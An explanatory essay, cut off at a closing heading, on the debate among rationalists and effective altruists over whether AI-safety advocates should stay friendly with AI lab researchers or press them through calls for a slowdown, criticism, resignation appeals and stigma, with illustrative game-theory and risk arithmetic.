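# Rationalist arguments for staying friendly with AI lab researchers

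## The two 2022 essays and what their authors meant

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe argue that they should stay on good terms with the researchers who build it. Their reasons are mostly practical. Researchers who like you will talk to you and show you their systems. Some may come to work on safety themselves, and their employers may agree to common safety rules. A campaign of shaming would put all of that at risk, and it would hurt the most careful companies first, because the careless ones would ignore it. Most people who hold this view, the cooperative position, belong to two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists are a loose community that grew up around the web forum LessWrong and has worried about AI since the 2000s. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them prioritize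 AI.

In this debate, an AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Capabilities research makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research is meant to keep them from causing serious harm, and much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Labs employ people to do both, and a single piece of work can contribute to both. The AI safety community includes independent researchers, writers, funders and campaigners as well as the labs' own safety teams. Its members most fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, and the superintelligence that might follow it.

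People usually trace the cooperative position to two 2022 essays, one by Scott Alexander and one by Katja Grace. This attribution is doubtful because Alexander says he was surveying other people's opinions, and Grace set out the argument to dispute it.

### Oil companies and environmentalists at the same party

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* on 8 August 2022. He began by asking readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell worked on capabilities, Greenpeace and the Sierra Club worked on safety, and everyone went to the same parties. In this community, Greta Thunberg might tire of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander wrote that AI safety already worked like this, with two of the biggest safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest capabilities companies.

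From inside a lab, the arrangement looks sensible, since the people who build airplanes also try to stop them crashing. It looks odd only to someone who believes that unaligned AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to align it, and that the best hope is to delay superintelligence until somebody does. Many people in AI safety believed all of that, and Alexander reported that readers of his posts on the subject most often asked why these people did not treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He ruled out anything violent or illegal and described milder measures. One was to glare a little at a friend who takes a capabilities job, instead of admiring the project. Another was to press for rules heavy enough to hold the industry back, as European rules had done to genetically modified crops and American rules to nuclear power.

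He pointed to two earlier LessWrong posts that asked the same thing. "What an Actually Pessimistic AI Containment Strategy Looks Like", by a user called lc, proposed going to the researchers directly, modeled on Israel's effort against Iran's nuclear program. Lc reasoned that very few people can do work at the level of a top lab, so each one who stops makes a difference. The methods would be nonviolent: talking to researchers, persuading them to leave AGI work or steer their organizations toward something else, and building a social consensus against the work. Lc had already tried this in conversation with members of EleutherAI, an open research collective, with some success.

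The other post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, came from a user using the name of the agronomist Norman Borlaug and was aimed at governments and the public. Borlaug wanted Congress to set up a committee on "AI bias and public welfare" with the power to approve or refuse every new model. Universities would put AI papers through an onerous ethics review. A publicity campaign would find people whom AI had already hurt, such as workers who had lost their jobs, and bring them before lawmakers. Borlaug's real concern was extinction risk, but the pitch hardly mentioned it, and some readers objected to that. A year later Borlaug conceded that the post had been written in an emotional state and without enough care. Borlaug said a better plan would require new systems to meet a reasonable standard of interpretability, meaning that people can tell what goes on inside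 them.

Borlaug's post also shows that the cooperative position was already common before Alexander's essay. In it, Borlaug complains that people kept excusing inaction by saying they could not risk alienating researchers at the top labs.

### Companies that safety people founded

Alexander's answer to the puzzle was partly that people worried about AI had started the leading AI companies because of that worry. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2008. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had talked of pausing as superintelligence came near so that the world's best minds could go over the systems in minute detail, and had raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao. Alexander said he was guessing that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place under careful leaders. That would have avoided a race dynamic, in which developers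 compete to be first and have less time for safety.

OpenAI is harder to explain this way. The press introduced it as Elon Musk's company for making sure that AI did not destroy the world, and its founding statement mentioned how much damage AI could do. Yet its creation probably started a race with DeepMind, and Alexander admitted that he had never fully understood what the founders were thinking. Sam Altman, the chief executive, offered the explanation that AI might help against dangers such as asteroids. Alexander compared this with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact at 0.0001% per century and the chance of extinction from building AI too fast at 10%. By those estimates, the risk from AI is 100,000 times the risk from asteroids. Alexander allowed that the argument is stronger if the asteroid stands for engineered plagues or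 nuclear war.

Anthropic came last, when some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to build what they presented as an even more safety-conscious company. It raised $580 million, most of it from rationalists and effective altruists. Alexander thought it was probably only a matter of time before Anthropic, too, was building what its founders had warned about.

This history explains why the friendship exists, but it makes it harder to argue that the friendship works. A safety advocate who shuns the labs is shunning former colleagues and, in some cases, companies that fellow advocates funded. But three attempts at a careful AI company had produced three competitors. Alexander seems to have noticed this problem, since he titled this part of the essay "No, We Will Not Stop Hitting Ourselves".

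### What Alexander said he meant

Later in the essay, Alexander described the labs and the safety community as being in a sort of alliance, and asked whether the safety side should keep it or turn on the companies. He borrowed the term "defect" from game theory, where it means to break off cooperation for one's own gain. He listed access to models, recruits and the chance of joint rules as reasons to keep the alliance, and called the argument for betrayal "pretty slim, actually".

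Readers took the whole essay as an argument against slowing AI, and Alexander corrected them twice. On 18 September 2022 he linked to Michaël Trazzi's interview with Grace, part of which was labelled "Contra Scott Alexander". He wrote that he wasn't sure Grace disagreed with him, because he had meant the post as "an overview of different opinions rather than a strong defense of one side". By the following March people were citing him as an authority. In *Open Thread 268* (2023) he asked them to stop, and wrote of slowing AI, "I'm not against it." He explained that every few weeks someone had been publishing an essay that called for slower AI but gave no specifics; everyone agreed, and nothing happened. He had wanted to move the discussion past that stage, but people kept writing such essays and now blamed him for the inaction.

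Both corrections concern slowing AI, and neither retracts the passage on the alliance, which reads as Alexander's own judgment. The essay is also more favorable to regulation than its reputation suggests. Alexander considered rules under which only three big companies could research AGI, and only slowly and carefully. As a sort of libertarian, he disliked the idea, but he said he would accept it if nothing else would do. Anyone who cites him against a slowdown has misread him, but there is a fair case for citing him in support of staying friendly with the labs, though he made that point as part of a survey and did not argue it at length.

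### Grace and the people she was answering

Grace worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December, reduced Alexander's essay to three worries: that slowing down would lose an arms race, that the whole world cannot coordinate, and that agitating for slower progress is "defecting" against capabilities researchers who are good friends of the safety community. Grace added seven more objections she had collected over months of conversation, for example that delay is futile and that regulators would not know what they were regulating. She wanted to argue with most of them.

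She replied to the worry about friendship that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, so asking for caution does not betray them. She called the friendship lovely for its own sake and greeted her "AI capabilities friends" in the middle of the list. Her first guess about whether to slow AI down was a strong "probably", and her main complaint was that people around her had dismissed the idea without thinking about it. She used "slowing down" broadly, to include less funding for AI in general, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until someone could show that they were safe.

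Grace cited Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky as people who held the worry themselves. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that an attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because voters and politicians like new technology and the jobs and cures that come with it. He also thought it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". This goes further than most versions of the cooperative position, since it implies that even impersonal lobbying would alienate researchers. Byrnes did not object to the goal itself. Replying to lc's post, he wrote that he might wish for top researchers to stop if he had a magic wand, but he objected to treating them as the enemy when they could become allies.

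Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to warn about superintelligence. Grace presents him as worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs. He does not represent the cooperative position well, though. The doubts about slowing down that Grace quotes in her notes have nothing to do with staying friendly with labs. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide shutdown of the most advanced AI development.

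Less famous people also held this view, and some gave it up. One participant in the discussion of lc's post had argued for years against calling for bans. This person reasoned that governments had barely managed to limit fossil fuels even with a separate profession of climate scientists behind them. In AI, the only acknowledged experts worked in the industry, so winning the industry over seemed better than antagonizing it. The participant changed their mind because the expected arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left less time for persuasion, and because a ban no longer seemed likely to get easier as the danger became plain.

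### A shared hope

The two groups may get along for a simpler reason, which is that they want the same future. Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague of Grace's, argued this in AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, where he took up Alexander's comparison. Both safety and capabilities researchers think that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for building one, but they disagree about how hard AGI will be to align. Heninger pointed out that outsiders may reject any part of this. They may doubt that humanity should have utopian goals, think that its main problems are social, or prefer to work on disease and energy shortages directly.

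Most environmentalists do not share the oil industry's hopes in this way. Heninger divided them into those who want less economic activity, those who want plentiful energy from other sources, and those who accept fossil fuels and try to make them cleaner, with safer pipelines or carbon capture. Only the third group would fit in at the oil industry's parties, and he thought AI safety researchers were like them. He wished AI had more people who, like the advocates of alternative energy, want long-term progress, and who refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable.

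Heninger was describing a community he knew and had no survey data. If he is right, much of the closeness between the groups came about without anyone choosing it as a strategy, and the strategic arguments are partly after-the-fact justifications for a friendship that would have existed anyway. The arguments could still be right, but they are worth checking carefully because most of the people who make them would like them to be true.

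### Slowing AI, criticizing companies, shunning people

People in this debate often treat three separate questions as one: whether to advocate a slowdown, whether to criticize companies, and whether to stigmatize their individual employees. Some people answer yes to one and no to another.

Slowdown advocacy means arguing or lobbying for slower AI development, which a person can do without hostility to anyone. Lab employees have come close to it themselves. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, covers a letter from staff at the leading labs who want it to be possible to control the pace of frontier AI development. The signatories included Jan Leike and Chris Olah of Anthropic, Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Being able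 to set the pace is a smaller demand than slowing down now, but it is hard to call it a betrayal of AI researchers when so many of them signed the letter.

People can criticize a company severely without attacking its staff. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that governments should probably ban Microsoft from training large AI models, and that the world should buy back Microsoft's share of OpenAI and give it to more responsible investors. In the post's full title, he also calls for "less vilification of OpenAI". Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has attacked Anthropic and effective altruists' ties to it, and singled out Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Yet he also thought effective altruism had probably reduced the risk from AI on balance, though he was very unsure. Much of this criticism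 is about whether a lab's safety work changes what the lab builds or only improves its image, which critics call safety-washing.

Stigma is social disapproval of a job or the people who do it, ranging from coolness to exclusion. The glare at a friend in Alexander's essay is a mild case, and the consensus against AGI work that Lc hopes for would be a stronger one. The cooperative position has the most at stake here, because a researcher can agree with a proposed law, or put up with an attack on an employer, more easily than with a snub from friends. However, it is hard to stigmatize the work without stigmatizing the worker. Grace lists "agitate for stigmatization of risky actions" among the ways to slow AI, but someone whose full-time job is the risky action will probably take it personally.

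## The case for good relations with lab researchers

In his survey, Alexander gave four reasons for keeping the alliance with the labs, but he mostly didn't discuss the assumptions behind them. Those assumptions differ, so if one argument fails, the others can still hold. People on the forums have since added arguments about individual jobs and about what lab employees should say in public.

### Shame and the careful companies

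Alexander expected that if the safety community shamed AI companies the way climate activists shame oil companies, it would do the most damage to those most sensitive to shame. In 2022 those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff mixed with safety advocates and took their arguments seriously. If their leaders changed their minds, or their employees complained and quit, he expected the lead to pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook, had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Alexander thought OpenAI, by contrast, would probably try whatever half-baked alignment methods were available, even if they took time and money.

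Using dates he admitted were made up, he asked whether we would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. American regulation might hold back both companies but would not bind China, so he added a third possibility, that China would build it in 2048.

Whether shaming the leading lab reduces risk depends on how long it delays superintelligence, how much more dangerous the follower is, and how much safety improves with each year of waiting. In an invented example, the careful leader has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it builds superintelligence. The follower would have a 30% chance if it got there on the same date, but each year of delay lowers that by 2 percentage points because researchers use the time to work on alignment. If shaming stops the leader and the follower gets there four years after the leader would have, the risk is 30 − (2 × 4)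 = 22%, which is worse than 20%. At five years the risks are equal, and with any longer delay shaming reduces the risk. The break-even delay is the gap in risk divided by the yearly improvement, here 10 ÷ 2 = 5 years.

| Invented case | Risk without shaming | Risk with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Follower takes the lead and finishes four years later | 20% | 22% |
| Follower takes the lead and finishes six years later | 20% | 18% |
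| Leader loses six months but still finishes first | 20% | 19% |
| Both companies start at 20%; follower finishes four years later | 20% | 12% |

If shaming barely slows the leader, the follower never overtakes it and Alexander's worry doesn't apply. The leader's risk falls by a point, provided it uses the six months as well as the follower would have. But a campaign might drive away the leader's safety staff, and if that adds more than one point, shaming still raises the risk overall. If the two companies are equally careful, it doesn't matter which one leads, and any delay helps.

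So the argument works only if the leading company is significantly more careful than a competitor close behind it, and shame would not sway that competitor. Alexander recognized that the length of the delay mattered, and allowed that the true dates might be 2030 and 2060. Thirty extra years, he granted, might transform alignment research so much that even skeptics would pay attention. The same arithmetic applies to China. If the risk falls by 2 percentage points a year, a Chinese project that finished eight years after OpenAI would have to start with a risk below 36% for the delay to be worth it. Nobody knows any of these numbers, and the gap in care is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what a company would do in a situation that no company has yet faced.

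Critics can also reply that shame could make hiring harder for careless AI companies as well as careful ones. One participant in a LessWrong discussion wanted talented people to feel dirty about joining any AI company.

### Safety teams and their colleagues

Alexander next argued that the labs had been very nice to the safety community. Many had safety teams, which he insisted were not window-dressing. The companies paid them well and let them work on the newest models, "because the companies like AI safety". If the safety community declared war on the labs, it might lose all of this.

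This assumes that the labs support safety research partly out of goodwill, and that they would blame their own safety staff for the behavior of outsiders. One objection is that a company will pay for some of this research even without goodwill. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about safety jobs at the big labs, points out that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help a company turn them into products. Hostility would not endanger that work, but goodwill may matter a lot for research that a lab supports without any commercial reason, such as a study of how its own systems might deceive people, and hostility could endanger it.

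Safety staff may also change the people around them. A commenter who disagreed with the post thought capabilities researchers would come to care more about safety by having lunch every day with a worried colleague than by talking only among themselves. Even a safety researcher with no power could keep track of what the lab was doing, leave a paper trail of internal concerns and blow the whistle on reckless behavior. It would also help to have someone already inside the lab, since its internal politics might change. The post's author agreed that whistleblowing would be valuable but had not seen enough of it, and asked when safety staff would resist if not now.

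A 2023 career review by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, said that most employees can't change many particular decisions, but a good employee can become part of an organization's "conscience". The review recommended spending almost all of one's working time doing the job well, since criticism counts for more from a high performer.

This argument assumes that the worried person changes the lab more than it changes them. Some of the experts 80,000 Hours consulted doubted this. They warned that people should always expect a workplace to affect them psychologically, so someone could come to care less about safety without ever hearing a good argument for it. The review suggested countering this by continuing to spend time with safety people outside the lab. That gives advocates of cooperation another reason to oppose shunning, because an employee whose old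 friends have dropped them has only colleagues left to talk to.

A participant in another forum discussion argued that when a worried employee quits a lab, the replacement is on average slightly less competent and far less aware of the risks. If only worried people listen to calls to quit, AI development slows a little and the labs become much less cautious. The reply was that this compares quitting with doing nothing, when the same person could put the same effort into opposing the lab from outside. Whether that works better depends on how much the lab can still be reformed.

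### Friends who take lab jobs

If it helps to have worried people inside the labs, it seems perverse to punish them for going there. Eevee (2023) wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* ("EAs" are effective altruists) after overhearing a remark at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone had joked that a friend at a large AI safety organization was "selling out", because the organization also advanced capabilities. Eevee thought the joke mostly harmless but wanted to stop the attitude from spreading. Eevee argued that criticizing organizations was fine, but that people should leave each other's career choices alone unless asked.

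Eevee gave three reasons for staying on good terms with lab researchers. A stranger can't tell whether someone took a lab job for the pay, because they sincerely believe the lab has a good plan, or because they believe the role does good even if the lab does harm. People also respond badly to unsolicited advice. And since nobody knows which strategy for making AI safe will work, dividing the community into true safety people and lab people makes enemies of those who are trying in good faith.

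Readers voted the post down to −4, partly because many took it as a defense of capabilities researchers. Eevee then struck out the words "AI capabilities" and added a note that the post was about people who do safety work at large labs. In the comments, Eevee agreed that choosing cutting-edge capabilities work when other jobs were available seemed morally wrong. Eevee also thought it was fair to tell a lab's safety researchers that their approach would fail or that they should work elsewhere, but unacceptable to tell them that working there proved they were not serious about safety.

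The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer fits the title or the rule about unsolicited advice. The commenter levin pointed out that telling someone to change jobs is criticism, and that the first two reasons would protect cigarette advertisers. Another commenter, Larks, said nobody should wait for permission to tell a friend not to drive drunk. Larks still agreed with the title, because Larks's hopes for AI depended on people in the industry coming to worry about safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that a lab can label almost any job as safety work.

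The remaining argument is a rule of good faith that outsiders should judge safety staff by their work and their reasons before considering their employer. The rule assumes that outsiders can tell safety work from work that is only called safety work.

### Recruits

Most AI researchers who might one day work on safety are not at the big labs. Alexander listed undergraduates, graduate students, academics and people on open-source projects, and thought they were neutral to positive about safety. They also like AI research. If the safety community tried as hard as possible to stop that research, these researchers might come to see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. The community might still convert a few, but with more difficulty. Byrnes thought the damage would last, since a researcher who has been insulted once will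 dismiss a better argument later as something they have already heard.

The argument assumes that safety research is short of people whom only the wider AI field can supply, and that those people care what the safety community thinks of them. It also assumes that friendliness moves more researchers toward safety than it moves safety people toward capabilities. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed this in 2022. One of them, Agrippa, kept meeting capabilities researchers at effective altruist events and could not understand why nobody objected. Agrippa argued for ostracizing them, as people there would presumably ostracize a lobbyist for the nuclear arms industry.

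Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, disagreed at the time. He granted that capabilities work might be one of the most harmful things a person could do directly, though he was fairly uncertain, but he thought it was also one of the most valuable ways to build skills. He preferred to keep the existing norm of charity until people could learn as much by going straight into alignment, and even after that, he thought charity might attract more talent. Agrippa summed up his reasoning as a trade in which one safety researcher is worth tolerating five capabilities researchers, though Ngo gave no number in his comment about skills.

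Adding five capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, which is Agrippa's ratio, may be defensible. A commenter in a later discussion supposed, for illustration, that the world had 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. Adding 500 to the first group and 100 to the second would grow capabilities by 5% and safety by 10%. That is an improvement if the balance between the two fields matters most, but if the number of years left matters most, the extra 500 people may use up more time than the extra 100 can make up for. Agrippa also doubted that most people who planned to start in capabilities and switch to safety would ever do so.

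When Agrippa asked for his thoughts four years later, Ngo wrote that Agrippa had been "significantly closer to the correct position than I was". He did not endorse ostracism, though. He said that a better position than either would have been to ask whether anyone could draw a clear line between alignment and capabilities research, and how, if the two are so similar, one could be extremely good and the other extremely bad. Without a clear line, nobody can count five of one and one of the other, which undermines the trade, and it is also hard to decide whom to shun. According to *What just happened?*, an essay on the alignment field's failures, an extreme fear of criticizing in public helped blur the distinction, which would make friendliness partly responsible for the problem.

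In 2023, during a debate about pausing AI, Ngo made a broader case about culture. *richard_ngo's Quick takes* contrasted a safety community that excites good machine-learning researchers with one that organizes itself around opposing AI. Ngo worked at OpenAI, which he highlighted after a reader asked him to. He too wanted AI development to go more slowly, and he thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. He worried about smaller signals, such as safety researchers hesitating to pay for ChatGPT. The money was trivial, but he asked whether hacker culture could have grown up among people who boycotted computers. He argued that people do their best research when the problem fascinates them, and that a gloomy movement would attract fewer such people.

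One reader countered that the technical community might achieve too little, too slowly, while drawing more talent into capabilities research, and that the activist community might win laws and large sums of money, as environmentalists have. Ngo replied that alignment research is much harder to speed up with money than clean energy is.

### Rules written with the companies

Alexander's last reason was that friendly companies might cooperate on stopgap measures. He knew of a team trying to get all the companies to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Friendly companies might also help draft regulation. He compared this with the drug industry, where big firms, unlike their smaller rivals, have the lawyers and lobbyists to cope with heavy regulation. If Hassabis paused DeepMind's work when it neared superintelligence, as he had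 suggested he might, other friendly companies might join him.

Staying friendly with lab researchers works only if the companies keep their promises when doing so becomes difficult. It is easy to promise now to slow down near the end of the AI race, but companies would have to keep that promise when the race is closest and the prize largest. Verification would help, and friendship is a poor substitute for it.

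If strict regulation protects the biggest companies from competition, they have a reason to support it whether or not they like the people proposing it. Good relations may then have more effect on the details of the rules, since companies know things about their own systems that legislators do not. But a company that helps write the rules can also make them easy on itself.

### Speaking out from inside

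In 2025 a LessWrong post urged safety researchers at the labs to publicly support a ban on AGI. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind, apparently Neel Nanda, refused. He did not think a ban was politically achievable, and he thought a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce his influence inside the company. He believed he did good there through his research and by pushing the company to be safer in targeted ways. He also said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, were willing to make such statements, and that politicians had already heard the same warnings from more famous people.

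He said that large companies let employees speak to journalists or go on podcasts only if they trust them not to cause bad headlines. An employee who used an interview to call the whole industry reckless would probably keep the job but lose permission to give more interviews. Someone who kept doing it against instructions would be more likely to be fired. He recommended writing internal memos instead, and sharing real examples of alarming AI behavior on popular company channels.

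This argument assumes that the influence is real and that speaking out would destroy it. An advocate of a global ban who had written a book on the subject replied that policymakers were confused about the danger partly because people at the labs never said plainly that they would rather everyone stopped. If twelve respected people at one lab said so, that might be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say. The risk of speaking out also varies by employer. A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote in the same discussion that Earth's approach to AI was "incredibly reckless", and reported regularly saying such things at work without much social penalty, but did not expect every lab to be the same.

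The DeepMind researcher's argument is about what employees should say, so it gives outsiders no reason to keep quiet. It also makes one supposed benefit of access, hearing researchers' views in public, less valuable. He advised audiences to assume that anyone publicly representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind, and he admitted that people who watched his own interviews might draw some wrong conclusions.

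## The case for open pressure, from calls for caution to personal stigma

People who reject the cooperative position want different things. Some only want to ask for slower AI development without being accused of betrayal. Others want lab employees to resign, and a few want everyone who knows those employees to shun them.

### Whether a call for caution betrays anyone

Grace objected above all to the word "defecting". Cooperation requires both sides to give something up, and she could not see what the capabilities researchers were giving up. The safety side held back from saying what it wanted, while the capabilities researchers went on building dangerous AI. She allowed that this might follow naturally from who holds the power, but wrote that in that case people should say "we might get punished" and not "we shouldn't defect". She also argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger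 the world, so making them proceed more carefully does not wrong them.

Many researchers share this fear. Grace relied on surveys of the field for evidence of this, but lab employees have since spoken for themselves in the open letter on pacing AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports 1,224 signatories, and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) reported in July that the signatories were petitioning the US government.

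Grace conceded that the case would be harder if the researchers were confident that they would not destroy the world and she merely disagreed with them. Those researchers would not see caution as a favor. Some might retaliate, and losing access or recruits would do just as much harm whether or not the pressure was called a betrayal. The label still matters to the decision, because people think they must not betray others, whereas they can weigh other harms against the benefits.

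She also worried that talk of betrayal could cause the hostility it warns of. Someone who describes every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" gives the partner a reason to feel hurt by something innocent. If safety people call a request for regulation treachery, researchers may come to see it that way.

Finally, Grace asked who "we" are. Even if the AI safety community must avoid annoying the labs, most people with a stake in AI do not belong to that community, have no such friendship to lose, and could press for a slowdown themselves. This works only if researchers can tell the two groups apart, and a researcher who traces a new law back to arguments from LessWrong may not care who lobbied for it.

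Grace did not rule out harsher pressure either. Her list of ways to slow AI includes stigmatizing risky actions and getting people to stop even when they disagree, through negotiation, payments or "public reproof". She thought broad condemnation would influence job choices, lab policies and national laws. She noted that a norm can survive even if few people agree with the reasons for it, because people fear punishment for breaking it and for failing to punish others who do. She also argued that opponents can hold back a technology without understanding it, as happened with genetic engineering. She is probably right about that, but Alexander worried about which companies would slow down, and opponents who know little about AI are unlikely to spare the careful ones.

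### The race as a game

Alexander feared that pressure on the leading labs would let someone worse take the lead. Grace examined this kind of reasoning with a simple two-player game in which each player chooses whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of doom, in which case both players lose 10 units. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 units from the other.

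A player who builds alone therefore expects −1 + ½(10) + ½(−10) = −1. The player who abstains loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the catastrophe. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each expects −1 + ½(−10) = −6.

| Your expected payoff | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You abstain | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If your rival builds, you get −6 by building and −10 by abstaining. If your rival abstains, you get 0 by abstaining and −1 by building. The game can therefore settle with both building or both abstaining, though both players would prefer that both abstain. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side does best by building, no matter what the other does.

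In this game, slowing down gives up the lead if the rival will build regardless, but if the rival would stop when you stopped, racing gives up the best result for both of you. Anyone who says that a slowdown simply gives the lead away is therefore assuming that the rival would keep building, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

The result also depends on the chance of doom. With the other numbers unchanged, a chance of doom below 45% turns this into an ordinary arms race, and above 90% building is never worthwhile, even if a rival builds. Players copy each other only when the chance is between those two figures. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept the whole setup and still race. Grace said she had made up the numbers and that the real thresholds would be different.

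Even at 50%, the players need a lot of trust. If you think your rival will build with probability q, building is worth −1 − 5q on average, and abstaining is worth −10q. Building is better whenever q is above 20%, so holding back makes sense only if you are at least 80% sure your rival will too. The game therefore gives little support for asking one company to stop alone, and much more for a joint halt with inspections.

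Grace also tried a more elaborate model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, your rival does no safety work, and an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom. If you worked only on safety, your chance of finishing first would drop from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work would carry over to the rival. Working only on safety is still the better choice in this example, because a half-safe victory for the rival is better than an unsafe victory for you. Grace doubted that these models were very good and thought only that they were better than the intuition in favor of racing. The result depends heavily on the rival using half of your safety work, since a rival who ignores your research gets no safer. People probably share research more readily when they are on speaking terms, which favors the cooperative position.

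Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argued that people can race without a good reason to, just as chess champions might play furious chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She was replying to the many people who still found it absurd to deny that AI is a race when the companies say they are racing. She compared AI developers to cities that each haul a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The distinction between racing and having a good reason to race matters to her because companies use the race to justify endangering other people and not even trying to coordinate.

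The main reply, in the comments on *AI as a Trojan horse race*, was that all the cities are inside the same walls. If a rival's AI turns out to be misaligned, it destroys you too, so you gain nothing by leaving your own horse outside. One commenter concluded that the only rational strategies for a player are to play as hard as possible or to find a way to stop the whole game. The commenter added that nearly everyone else on Earth is not a player and has no good outcome to hope for. The reply exposes a flaw in the metaphor, but not in the earlier game, where the player who abstains loses 10 if the rival builds. It also doesn't undermine Grace's practical advice, since she wants people to try to stop the whole game.

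Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, and all are building it. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked whether the people best placed to arrange a mutual pause really couldn't do it if they sat down together and decided they wanted one. They would also need the leader of China, and she asked whether none of them had his phone number. This is more a taunt than an argument, and a chief executive who agreed to a pause would still have to answer to investors. But if four rich and well-connected people have barely tried to coordinate, we can learn little from their failure about whether coordination is possible.

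### Asking people to leave

Some critics appeal directly to the staff that companies need in order to race. Joe Rogero wrote in June 2025 that several promising software engineers had asked him whether to work at a leading lab, and that he always told them no. He made no exception for safety jobs. He argued that most safety work at the labs helps them build larger models, or gives them an excuse to, without addressing the hard problems of alignment. One of his examples was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers and made chatbots into something companies could sell. Developers can even use tests for dangerous capabilities as targets for improving performance.

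Rogero credited the labs with some landmark research, but he doubted that one more researcher would change much, and thought a binding agreement might stop that person from sharing important findings elsewhere. He was sympathetic to having whistleblowers inside, but expected labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior people, some of whom already said in private that they would sound the alarm. A whistleblower usually gets one chance, and there might never be a clear moment to take it. As for steering a lab from inside, Rogero thought "this game was already played, and the incentives won". A newcomer would have to gain influence without being changed by the lab, push against its financial interests and survive the backlash.

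Rogero also disputed the claim that a worried employee is better than whoever would otherwise get the job. The claim holds only if the worried employee doesn't speed up capabilities more than the replacement would, improves safety where there are few chances to do so, and has nothing better to do elsewhere. He rejected the last condition outright because he thought policy work badly needed people with technical skills. His case is more convincing for new recruits than for senior staff, who may already have access and influence that newcomers lack, though he advised existing employees to move as well.

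Others pressure the organizations that send people to the labs. Remmelt, who wrote *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, had asked 80,000 Hours to change how it advertised lab jobs. It presented them as handpicked ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems, though some were in product engineering or IT support. Remmelt argued that if such groups stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain on safety. 80,000 Hours removed one listing and defended the rest, saying that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Dropping the recommendations would cause lab jobs to lose some prestige without shaming anyone personally.

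On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, published the most prominent appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He addressed it to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. A week earlier, he had briefed the UN Security Council, where Altman and Amodei gave similar speeches. Altman had said that "we have a choice in front of us", but Bengio thought the company heads were not acting as if they believed it. He did not expect governments to regulate in time, and he thought the labs' safety work was doing too little to slow the race.

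Bengio also quoted Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Coxon described people there as resigned to the race and trying to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Coxon and these colleagues seem to have agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to stay.

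Bengio said he was not judging those who stayed, and granted that they had real reasons, above all the information and resources they could use for good. But he also told them that if they truly prioritized safety, it was time to leave. That strongly suggests that anyone who stays does not truly prioritize safety, which is close to what Eevee thought nobody should say to a lab's safety staff. He could at least offer them somewhere to go, so he was recruiting as well as warning them. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safe AI, had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

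### Standing among friends

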